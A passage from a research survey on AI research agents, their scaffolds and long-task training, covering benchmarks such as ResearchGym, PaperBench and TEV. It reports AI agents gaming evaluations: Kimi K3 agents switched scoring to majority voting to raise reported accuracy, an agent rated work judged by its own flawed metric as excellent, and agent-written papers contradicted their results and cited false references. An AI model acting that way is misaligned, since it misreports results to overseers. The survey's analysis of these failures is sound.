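Harnesses still made a difference. With GPT-6 Astra, the smallest acceptable model had 15.3 million parameters under Sequential Search and 33 million under Heuresis, down from 50.3 million at the start. But a harness's complexity did not reliably predict how well it would do, and the best harness for one model could be among the worst for the other. AutoScientists used only 30 of its 100 experiments with GPT-6 Astra, so its low rank may partly reflect stopping early.

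*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found that a greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. One explanation for the success of simple search is that the greedy agent tended to do well when there were many possible improvements, while tree search and evolutionary search did better when improvements were rare. An agent that explored more widely only after it stopped making progress beat all six.

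Stronger models may also need less help from a scaffold. *YouRA*, a research agent, has components that track a project's state, control its progress and prompt the model to reflect. *YouRA* (2026) reports that removing any one component lowered the score with all three models tested, but least with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest.

### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI released a successor to its AI Scientist systems. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an orchestration layer, meaning software that coordinates ready-made coding agents. One agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks, and another runs the experiments. Several such workers can run in parallel and share what they learn. The system then runs follow-up experiments on the best program and writes a paper.

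Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomous research depends on the orchestration layer as well as the base model. To examine the layer's parts, they had the system improve a program that trains a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning. The trained model's accuracy on held-out test problems rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%.

Adding a second worker roughly halved the time to reach a single worker's best score, but four workers did no better than two. Two workers progressed more slowly when they could not see each other's results, but their final scores were not significantly different. With only three runs per set-up, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

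In another test, the team ran 70 research campaigns on five tasks, using 14 combinations of models and coding harnesses. An AI reviewer graded the resulting papers. The model mattered more than the harness, and no harness was best for every model. OpenCode, for example, ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol and first with Opus 5.

These results only partly support the team's conclusion. They show that parallel work and shared memory can save time, but not that they improve the final results. All the runs also used the orchestration layer, so none shows what the same agents would have achieved without it.

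### ResearchGym

Besides optimizing a given program, a research agent may have to come up with a method, implement it and test it on several datasets. RE-Bench, an early benchmark for open-ended machine-learning work, has seven problems with time limits of 8 to 32 hours. METR has since included the RE-Bench tasks in the time-horizon suite that the best models outgrew in May 2026.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent received the rest, including the data, the scoring program and the older methods the paper used as baselines. It had to invent a method that beat the best baseline. The five projects had 39 sub-tasks in total, mostly different datasets or settings for testing the method.

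An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the supplied baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run, on explaining predictions from time series, scored 0.589 on one of the project's two main measures, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the other measure, the agent's best score was below the baseline.

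Performance usually stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each project another 12 hours and $10 to see whether the budget was the limit. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

They also told the agent the central idea of the missing method, but it still failed to beat the baselines. They concluded that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. In a project on reinforcement learning, the agent understood the hint and planned to train a model that would generate extra practice data, but its program never produced any. The hint helped on a project about splitting scientific text into tokens, where the agent reached 83% of the published score, compared with 49% in its best run without the hint.

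The transcripts show several recurring failures:

- **Poor monitoring.** The agent spent more than 55 messages checking on a training job without noticing that it had stalled.
- **Poor coordination.** When Garikaparthi and colleagues added a tool for running experiments in parallel, results got worse. In one run, the agent launched three jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled them all after 52 minutes.
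- **Little variety.** In more than 20 runs on one project, every method was a variation on the same idea. More attempts of this kind add less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, with a limit of 24 hours and $20. Claude Code completed 43% of the sub-tasks and Codex 63%, but neither matched the published method on the main sub-task of any project. Because the models differed as well as the scaffolds, we can't tell from these runs what the scaffolds contributed. Two tree-search systems also did poorly, including ML-Master, which had done well on MLE-bench.

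These results are for models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is many times longer than GPT-5's, so a current model might do much better on the same projects, even in the same scaffold.

### ResearchArena

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) used newer models and let the agent choose its project. They built ResearchArena, a minimal scaffold that gives an agent a field of computer science and short guidelines for each stage of research. Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117.

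An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave an average score of 5.45 out of 10 to those from Claude Code, a minimal scaffold, and 5.06 to those from FARS, a heavily engineered research system. Claude Code cost about $9 per paper, and FARS about $1,040. But the reviewer's scores are weak evidence of quality, because it scored accepted papers at a major conference only 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points apart.

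Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers by hand and found these problems:

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the results or code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

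They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more computing power would help by having Codex repeat its work in eight fields on much faster H100 processors. Its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They concluded that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments, not compute.

This result supports a narrower conclusion than "compute is not the bottleneck." The test changed the hardware for one agent, and the paper gives the number of H100s as one in one place and eight in another. The test did not cover longer reasoning or choosing the best of many papers. Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper on average and often described its work as a pilot study. Faster processors can't improve a study if the agent doesn't use them to run more or larger experiments.

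### Where a larger budget helps

Extra compute most clearly helps when an agent can test many ideas quickly and trust the scores. On MLE-bench, extending PiEvolve's running time from 12 to 24 hours raised its medal rate from 52.0% to 61.3%. Toledo and colleagues found that their agents kept improving in runs of up to five days.

Agents can still waste much of the extra time. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build models from tables of data. The agents fixed the same bugs repeatedly on different branches of the search, and often left settings untuned even when they had plenty of budget remaining. Sharing known bugs and constraints across all branches and improving the prompts and search rules recovered some of the wasted compute.

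Even a score that is quick to compute stops being useful if the agent raises it without improving the result. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, AIDE's score on its own validation data kept rising for 24 hours, while its medal rate on hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. The search had often found a better program than the one submitted. Choosing the final program by its test score would have raised medal rates by at least 9 percentage points. At that stage, choosing better among the programs already found helps more than searching further.

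Quick experiments can also mislead an agent about longer ones. Chen and colleagues ran hour-long training with programs that agents had developed using ten-minute runs. One program stayed ahead of the original for about 51 minutes but finished behind it, because its learning rate had fallen too early for an hour-long run.

Lange and colleagues found that in two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent had switched the evaluation to a majority vote over several answers, which raised the reported accuracy without improving the training method. The automatic checks missed the change, and the researchers caught it only when they audited the runs by hand.

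ResearchGym had trustworthy scoring programs, but its experiments were slow. The GPT-5 agent took 99 minutes on average to make its first attempt at a project's main sub-task and made about eight attempts per run. An agent in Auto-Research Arena, by contrast, could run up to 100 experiments. With only about eight results to learn from, an agent depends much more on choosing good experiments and noticing quickly when one has failed.

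## What training on long tasks adds

Training might teach an agent to choose good experiments, notice failures early and keep working after a disappointing result. The most direct evidence comes from testing a model before and after training, in the same scaffold, on tasks that take hours. Researchers have published several such comparisons, but most changed something besides the length of the training tasks.

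### Web research agents

OpenAI's deep research is the best-known product of this kind of training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the model learned to plan and carry out a multi-step search, and to backtrack when it found something unexpected. The training tasks ranged from questions with a known answer to open-ended requests with a grading rubric. OpenAI's safety report on the product, *Deep research*, states that a reasoning model did the grading.

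At its launch in February 2025, deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*. The reasoning model o3-mini had scored about 13% at its high setting, and GPT-4o had scored 3.3%. On GAIA, deep research scored 72.57%, up from the previous record of 63.64%. These figures can't show how much the training contributed, because deep research also used a different model (a version of o3) and could browse the web and run Python.

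Within days of OpenAI launching Deep Research, Hugging Face and others built open copies by using prompts to connect existing models to search tools. These copies could not use o3, the model behind Deep Research, because OpenAI had not yet released it to outside developers, so a performance gap between a copy and the original could reflect the different models as well as the training. Later in 2025, Moonshot AI and Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train Kimi-Researcher and Tongyi DeepResearch for web research.

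The method also works on small open models. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to three of them. The best, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. All three were already reasoning models, so this training added to earlier reinforcement learning.

*AgentGym-RL* is more useful for comparing a model before and after training, because it used the same scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, in training and testing. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions with a search tool, and accuracy rose from 18.8% to 38.2%. The larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.5% without this training, and o3 scored 49.5%.

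In the same study, untrained models did better when they could take more turns, but their gains levelled off. The researchers then trained models with different turn limits. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but the model stopped improving early. With ten turns from the start, the model often fell into repetitive actions and training collapsed. Starting with a low limit and raising it gradually gave the best results. Longer practice therefore helped, but only after the model had learned the basics on shorter runs. Ten turns is still very short for research, where a run can take hundreds.

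### Learning to reproduce papers

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on runs that lasted for hours. They tested it on PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 20 machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper and has up to 12 hours to write code that reproduces its main results, without looking at the original code. A judging model then grades the code against a detailed rubric from the paper's authors. In the version Liu and colleagues used, the judge reads the code but nobody runs it, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent reproduced the results.

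Liu and colleagues started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model with 106 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search to give it basic skills as an agent. They call this version the baseline.

Liu and colleagues produced long training tasks with software that collected papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and wrote a rubric for each from the paper and its official code. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet then tried to reproduce the papers. They filtered its runs by quality and score, which left thousands of trajectories for the baseline to imitate.

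These trajectories were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers split them up:

1. They put the opening part of the run, with the task and the text of the paper, at the start of every piece.
2. They cut the rest of the run into pieces short enough to fit in the context window.
3. They let neighbouring pieces overlap, so that each piece begins with some turns from the one before.

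If p is the opening part, s an observation and a an action, a piece that starts at step t and covers L steps is

[p, s_t, a_t, …, s_(t+L−1), a_(t+L−1)]

Suppose the window holds the opening and 200 turns, and neighbouring pieces share 50 turns. A 700-turn run then becomes five pieces, and the last one covers turns 601 to 700. When the model learns to predict the teacher's action at turn 680, it sees the paper and turns 601 to 679, but not turns 1 to 600. It therefore learns to continue a long project from the original instructions and a recent stretch of work, as it must at run time once the early turns no longer fit in the window.

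Liu and colleagues then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. A full run can take more than 12 hours, too long to repeat thousands of times, so they stopped runs after a set time and had a judging model score the code as it stood. They raised the time limit from two hours to four and then to six. The judging model was different from the one in the official test, partly to keep the agent from learning to exploit the official judge's weaknesses.

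| Version | PaperBench score | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.63 | |
| After imitating the split trajectories | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| After reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| After reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| After reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

Imitation accounted for 72% of the total gain. It also made the agent work longer on each paper, from an average of 115 turns and 1.5 hours for the baseline to 733 turns and 8.9 hours.

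The larger gain therefore came from distilling a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scores 69.75 on the same test, above every version of KLong. This gain shows that one model can learn much of another's ability to do long tasks from examples. It doesn't show how Claude acquired that ability, and a developer that already has the best available model has no stronger one to distill.

Part of the gain may come from persistence. The test prompt includes an instruction to keep working until the time limit expires, but the baseline stopped with more than ten hours left. A scaffold that prompted the baseline to continue whenever it stopped might have recovered some of the difference, but Liu and colleagues report no such test. They had modified PaperBench's standard scaffold, for example by preventing agents from ending a task very early. These changes could distort comparisons with other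 models' scores, but they probably affect comparisons between versions of KLong less.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning stage is weaker. Between the imitation stage and the final version, scores rose on 14 of the 20 papers and fell on six. The average gain was 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, calculated from the differences between papers.

The experiment's longer time limits bear most directly on whether training tasks must be long. The six-hour version scored 5.3 points more than the two-hour version, but about a third of that difference came from one paper, on which the two-hour version scored 1.3 and the six-hour version 35.6. The six-hour version had also gone through more training, because the training stages ran in sequence. To separate the effect of the longer limit from that of the extra training, Liu and colleagues would have had to continue training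 another copy with the two-hour limit.

They also tested whether the gains carried over to other benchmarks, but only compared the model before and after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 304 of 500 | 314 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line jobs) | 7 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| SEC-bench (software security) | 15 of 300 | 23 of 300 |
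| MLE-bench, easiest contests (medals) | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Every result improved, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the baseline's scores on these benchmarks, so it is unknown how far the much larger gain from imitation would carry over to them.

### Rewarding partial progress

When only success earns a reward, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, as noted earlier. With success probability p and G attempts, the share of groups wasted in this way is

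(1 − p)^G

At G = 8, this is 66% when p = 5% and 92% when p = 1%. The problem is worst on long tasks, which a model rarely finishes before it has trained on them.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *TEV* by giving credit for partial progress. They built a training set of 1,170 tasks in software, data, AI research, mathematics, security, infrastructure and quantum computing. For each task, a program creates the correct answer and then damages it. In one example, the program generates a retail company's complete records, writes them as ordinary files, and adds faults such as duplicate and missing entries. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files.

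The program knows what the database should look like at every stage, so it can score unfinished work after each turn. Hu and colleagues define progress as

Φ(s) = Σ w_v × c_v(s)

where s is the current state of the agent's files, c_v is the score for stage v between 0 and 1, and the weights w_v add up to 1. No stage can score higher than the stages it depends on. A correct sales total calculated from a wrong table therefore earns nothing. The reward for a whole run is

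R = (1 if the agent submits a correct result, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

During training, each turn gets credit for the change in Φ and for later progress. An agent that overwrites a correct table loses credit. A fully correct submission earns 1.25 and a failed run at most 0.25, so an agent can't score higher by collecting partial credit than by finishing the task correctly.

Hu and colleagues checked the effect on 192 runs of the retail task, half by an untrained model and half by the trained one. No run received the reward for a correct submission, so with that reward alone, all 24 groups of eight runs would have been useless for training. The progress scores, however, differed within every group.

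They trained models of three sizes. The table shows the share of tasks that the two larger models solved in one attempt and in up to five. ALE-CM is the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The Terminal-Bench results cover tasks from the same fields.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | Five attempts: before | Five attempts: after |
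|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, ALE-CM | 12% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 9% | 14% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 20% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 29% | 37% | 56% | 56% |

Training mostly improved GLM-5.3-Flash's score on the first attempt. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, which fits the sharpening account. Qwen3.8-27B also improved with five attempts, from 17% to 28% on ALE-CM, but the percentages imply a set of only 18 tasks, so it went from solving three tasks to solving five. With five attempts, the trained Qwen3.8-27B matches GPT-6 Astra's 28%, but with one attempt it solves 16% and GPT-6 Astra solves 28%.

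The researchers designed the training tasks for the fields that ALE-CM covers. No training task shares a sequence of eight words with a test task, which makes copied answers unlikely. They chose Terminal-Bench tasks relevant to computing and mathematics, so the results show that the training transfers to new benchmarks within those fields.

The test tasks were much longer than the training tasks. In training, a run could use at most 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Hu and colleagues used to compare training sets, spent a median of 12.4 minutes on a training task. The Terminal-Bench tasks take an expert about eight hours. These two times aren't directly comparable, because one is for an agent and the other for a person. Gemini 3.6 Flash could not solve many of the training tasks, so they were hard even though they were fairly short.

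Training on long tasks did not help without suitable feedback. When Hu and colleagues trained the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same tasks but rewarded only correct final results, its average score on ALE-CM stayed at 0.25. With progress rewards, the score rose to 0.29, and each training step took about half as much computing time. Progress rewards require knowing the right answer for every stage in advance, which is possible for a damaged database but not for most research.

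### From terminal tasks to 12-hour research

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on long examples of ordinary computer work prepares a model for research. They used only supervised fine-tuning. Their system, TerminalHorizon, generated 1,535 tasks in 25 fields, from payroll to radio astronomy, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each task twice.

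Automatically generated tasks are often easier than they look. A task might ask the agent to write a function that the supplied files already contain, so the agent only has to change one number. To catch this, TerminalHorizon has an agent that did not build the task try to solve it. If the agent can skip the intended work, the system rebuilds the task. It then extends successful tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results.

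The model imitated 2,852 of DeepSeek's runs, which averaged 53 turns. Zou and colleagues selected runs for the quality of the work, whether or not the task was solved. They kept 93% of the runs, but DeepSeek solved only half of a sample of 100 tasks, so many of the examples must be failed attempts. These attempts show a model the diagnosis and changes of approach that published papers leave out.

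Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks, using the same scaffold for each benchmark before and after training, and the model improved on all of them. Its score rose from 46.8% to 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, a test of business software tasks, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel. The model also improved slightly on competition mathematics, from 86.7% to 93.3% on one set of 30 problems. These problems don't require sustained work with tools, so some of the benefit of training may come from imitating a stronger model in general.

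The research test used four problems from a benchmark called RSI-Exam. The trained and untrained models had 12 hours for each problem and the same scaffold. They could run their own experiments but did not see the hidden test results. Scores are out of 100:

| Problem | Score: untrained | Score: trained | Hours: untrained | Hours: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a warehouse robot's route | 14.6 | 39.7 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
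| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 27.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Playing the number game 2048 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 21.9 | 49.0 | 0.2 | 12.0 |

The 3D scanning problem shows most clearly what changed. The agent has to combine scans that each show the scene from one viewpoint. There was no official score, so the untrained model created its own, which measured how closely the result matched the first scan. A result can match that scan perfectly and still lack every surface visible only from other viewpoints. The model's result scored well by this measure, and the model rated the work excellent and stopped after 12 minutes.

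The trained model made a similar mistake at first. It then checked which scans the selected points came from and suspected that its measure rewarded copying the first scan. It left out one scan at a time and checked whether the result still covered what that scan showed. This revealed the missing surfaces, and the model changed its method.

The robot problem is weaker evidence for training. The aim was to complete deliveries with as few button presses as possible. On the practice problems, the untrained model found a solution averaging 286 presses, close to the trained model's final 281. The untrained model then removed an important part of its program and submitted a version that averaged 466. A scaffold that saved the best version, as AIDE does, would have prevented almost all of this loss.

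On the other three problems, the untrained model quit with more than ten hours left, and a scaffold could have made it continue. But more time might not have led it to question its measure of success in the 3D problem. Zou and colleagues did not test either model in a scaffold that saved the best version or kept the agent from stopping early. Each model had only one run per problem, so the size of the difference on any one problem is uncertain.

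### When experiments take different amounts of time

Training on real experiments is also difficult because experiments take different amounts of time. A simple statistical model may take a second to run and a better one several minutes. Training systems usually run many experiments in parallel and update the agent as results arrive, so the agent learns from more quick experiments than slow ones, which are more likely to hit a time limit.

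In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) saw this push an agent towards quick, weak solutions when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. In a contest to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher.

In their simplified account, an agent that chooses program x with probability π(x), where x takes Δt to run, collects about

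n = π(x) × T / Δt

results from it in a period T. If the agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute program and a ten-minute program, the faster one produces ten times as many updates. Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, so that Δt cancels out. They also divide by the average running time in each batch to keep the updates from becoming too large.

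With the correction, the agent found a slower but better method for the pizza contest, and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Across the experiments, the correction improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85% over ordinary training. Giving the agent partial credit when its program completed steps such as loading the data and training a model made a bigger difference, improving the best solutions by 22%. A separate, unchanging copy of the model inserted the lines of code that reported each step, to make it harder for the agent to claim credit for steps it had not completed.

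Yang and colleagues compared the trained model with much larger models that ran in AIDE without further training. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. They report that the small model did best overall in eight of 12 contests, although their published scores support only seven.

This comparison favours training in two ways. First, the researchers trained a separate copy of the small model for each contest, usually for one to three days, and tested it on the same contest. Second, they used the contest grader's score both as the training reward and to choose which of 128 final programs to report. AIDE had to choose its programs using its own validation data, which Toledo and colleagues found lowers its results. The experiment is good evidence that updating a model's weights can be an effective way to search for a solution to one problem, but it doesn't show that the model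 learned anything it could use on another problem.

### Whether the training tasks had to be long

Several models improved on tasks longer than those they had trained on:

| Model | Training | Longer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Hu and colleagues) | Runs of up to 64 tool calls | Tasks of about 8 expert hours | 4% to 10% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Zou and colleagues) | Imitation of runs averaging 53 turns | 12-hour research problems | Higher score on all four |
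| GLM-4.5-Air (Liu and colleagues) | Imitation of Claude's long runs, then its own runs of up to 6 hours | Papers with a 12-hour limit | 38.6 to 62.6 on PaperBench |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Mehta and colleagues, described earlier) | Shorter coding tasks | Software projects of up to 400 expert hours | 1 to 5 of 20 projects |

These results are evidence that training tasks don't have to be as long as the work a developer wants the model to do. Habits such as checking results and continuing after a first success evidently carry over to longer tasks. This would make sense if a medium-length task already gives an agent enough chances to make a mistake, discover it and recover.

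These results don't show that very short tasks would be enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash spent a median of 12.4 minutes on Hu and colleagues' training tasks, compared with a median of two minutes or less on those in each of the five other training sets they timed. Zou and colleagues used 53-turn runs, while the runs in nine other collections averaged between 4 and 16 turns.

Zou and colleagues report one comparison that suggests longer examples are better. The starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 41.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Another group trained it on about 327,000 runs, using a collection of tasks that took DeepSeek about 11 turns on average. The resulting model, RST-27B, scored 49.4%. With the same scaffold, the model trained on 2,852 longer runs scored 55.8%, a larger gain from fewer than 1% as many examples. But the two collections also differed in their subjects and in how their makers built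 the tasks and selected the runs, so length may not be the main reason for the larger gain.

A cleaner test would start from the imitating version of KLong and train two copies on the same papers with equal compute, limiting each training attempt to two hours for one copy and six for the other. Both copies would then have 12 hours on papers that neither had seen. If the six-hour copy did clearly better, the longer training attempts would be the likely reason.

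## Methods between training and inference

Two groups of methods are hard to classify as either training or elicitation. The first keeps an agent working after its trajectory outgrows the context window. It began as a scaffold technique, but developers now train models to do it. The second, test-time training, updates a model's weights while the model works on a single problem.

### Notes, progress logs and fresh sessions

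A longer context window only postpones the problem. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, an effect called context rot. Scaffolds typically start compaction when the window is 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). They differ in the prompt they use to get the summary and in what they keep word for word, such as recent turns or open files.

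Compaction alone was not enough for large software projects. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two failures when Opus 4.5 worked across many context windows on a short request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to infer what had been done. Later in a project, a new session would find much of the site working and prematurely declare the job finished.

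Anthropic's solution was to keep the state of the project in files:

1. In the first session, the agent writes a set-up script, a progress log and a list of required features. The website's list had over 200, all marked as failing.
2. Each later session starts with an empty context window. The agent learns where the project stands from the log and from the saved history of changes to the code.
3. The agent works on one feature at a time.
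4. Before the session ends, it leaves the code in working order and updates the log.

The model's weights stay the same. Anthropic gave no success rates for this harness, and VentureBeat noted that the demonstration covered only web apps.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) applied similar methods to science. Over a few days, Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its progress file listed failed approaches and why they had failed, so that later sessions would not try them again. An agent on the fine-tuning project could record the failed packing run in the same way.

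The new program's main outputs came within 1% of an established program's, but it was too inaccurate in some situations for regular use. The agent could test its work against the established program at any time, and Mishra-Sharma considers some check of this kind crucial to long autonomous work today. Mishra-Sharma also recommends a loop that prompts the agent to check whether it has finished each time it tries to stop.

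### Harness parts that newer models don't need

In a fresh session, the agent starts with an empty context window and a handoff file, whereas with compaction it continues a shortened conversation. Anthropic explained in a March 2026 follow-up that it had needed fresh sessions because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, even with compaction. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Anthropic dropped the fresh sessions and relied on compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into separate features, and the agent then worked coherently on a music program for over two hours.

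Anthropic kept two other agents in the harness, one that plans the product and one that tests it. In an earlier trial with Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game-making program whose games did not respond to the controls. The full harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a playable game. This was one example, and the engineer who built the harness judged it.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives figures for both compaction and written memory. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models may have written better summaries, searched better, or both. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed collection of documents, adding a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2% with no change to the model, so that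 gain came from the scaffold.

*CompactionRL* (2026) tested the effect of summary quality by changing the model that wrote the summaries while keeping the model that did the work fixed. Changing the summarizing model made a large difference to the results on software tasks.

### Training a model to manage its context

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In OpenAI's internal tests, it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. Its scores were higher than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex:

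| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | 66.3% | 79.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of training on compaction, because the newer model also reasoned for longer and had other new training.

The trained model still needs a scaffold that supports compaction. In its safety report, OpenAI says it let the model use up to ten context windows in cybersecurity tests, where it did much better than earlier models. Irregular, an outside testing company, had too little time to experiment with compaction. The model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of its 6 hard ones, while the older GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could have scored higher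 with fuller use of compaction.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) offers a more controlled comparison. Its agent can open a branch to work on one subtask. When the agent finishes the subtask, it writes a short report, and the scaffold removes the rest of the branch from the context. The agent decides when to do this, whereas ordinary compaction starts whenever the context window is nearly full.

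Sun and colleagues first prompted an open model with 36 billion parameters to work this way, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO rewarded only the final result. Their own version added penalties for doing lengthy work outside a branch, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls. They trained agents with other ways of handling context on the same data:

| Context method and window | BrowseComp-Plus: prompted | BrowseComp-Plus: trained | SWE-bench Verified: prompted | SWE-bench Verified: trained |
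|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000 tokens | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Full history, 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Automatic summaries, 32,000 tokens | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding, 32,000 tokens, ordinary GRPO | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, 32,000 tokens, with penalties | 42.0% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

The prompted scores measure the scaffold's effect on a fixed model. With the short window, folding raised the score by 13.4 percentage points on web research and 5.6 on software, but the long-window agent still scored higher. After training with the penalties, the folding agent beat the trained long-window agent clearly on web research, but by only three tasks out of 500 on software.

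Folding gained 20 points from training on web research questions. The agent with a short context window and no way to manage it gained 16 points from the same questions, so not all of folding's gain came from learning to manage context.

The penalties had a clearer effect on behaviour than on final scores. Ordinary GRPO lowered the share of software runs that the folding agent finished within its context limit from 78.1% to 61.2%, while training with the penalties raised it to 96.2%. With the penalties, the agent solved eight more problems on each benchmark than with ordinary GRPO.

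Ordinary rewards are a poor way to teach an agent to summarize, partly because success at the end of a run gives only indirect feedback on each summary (*RECAP*, 2026). *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a summary changes what the agent sees at every later step, so the situations it is learning to handle change as it learns to summarize differently. *SuffiCE* (November 2026) still considered methods that train a model to act and summarize together immature, because they are hard to get started and generalize poorly.

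Sun and colleagues found that their agent generalized to using more branches than its training tasks needed. Those tasks needed at most ten, but the agent used 32.6 on average when given 50 questions combined into one request. The questions did not depend on each other, so this does not show that the agent could carry out a much longer chain of dependent steps.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

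Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was a forerunner of test-time training for research. For a hard problem, it generated easier or related versions and continued reinforcement learning on them, using the formal language Lean to check its proofs. It then applied the updated model to the original problem.

Two newer systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, train a model on its own attempts at the target problem. Both build on the kind of search AlphaEvolve uses, in which models with frozen weights repeatedly revise the best programs found so far.

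In TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced, a run works as follows:

1. The system starts with a description of the problem, a program that scores solutions and a store of initial solutions.
2. It picks eight starting points from the store and has the model write 64 new attempts from each, 512 in all.
3. It scores the attempts and adds them to the store.
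4. It updates a small add-on to the model's weights, making the best attempts more likely.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, and returns the best solution.

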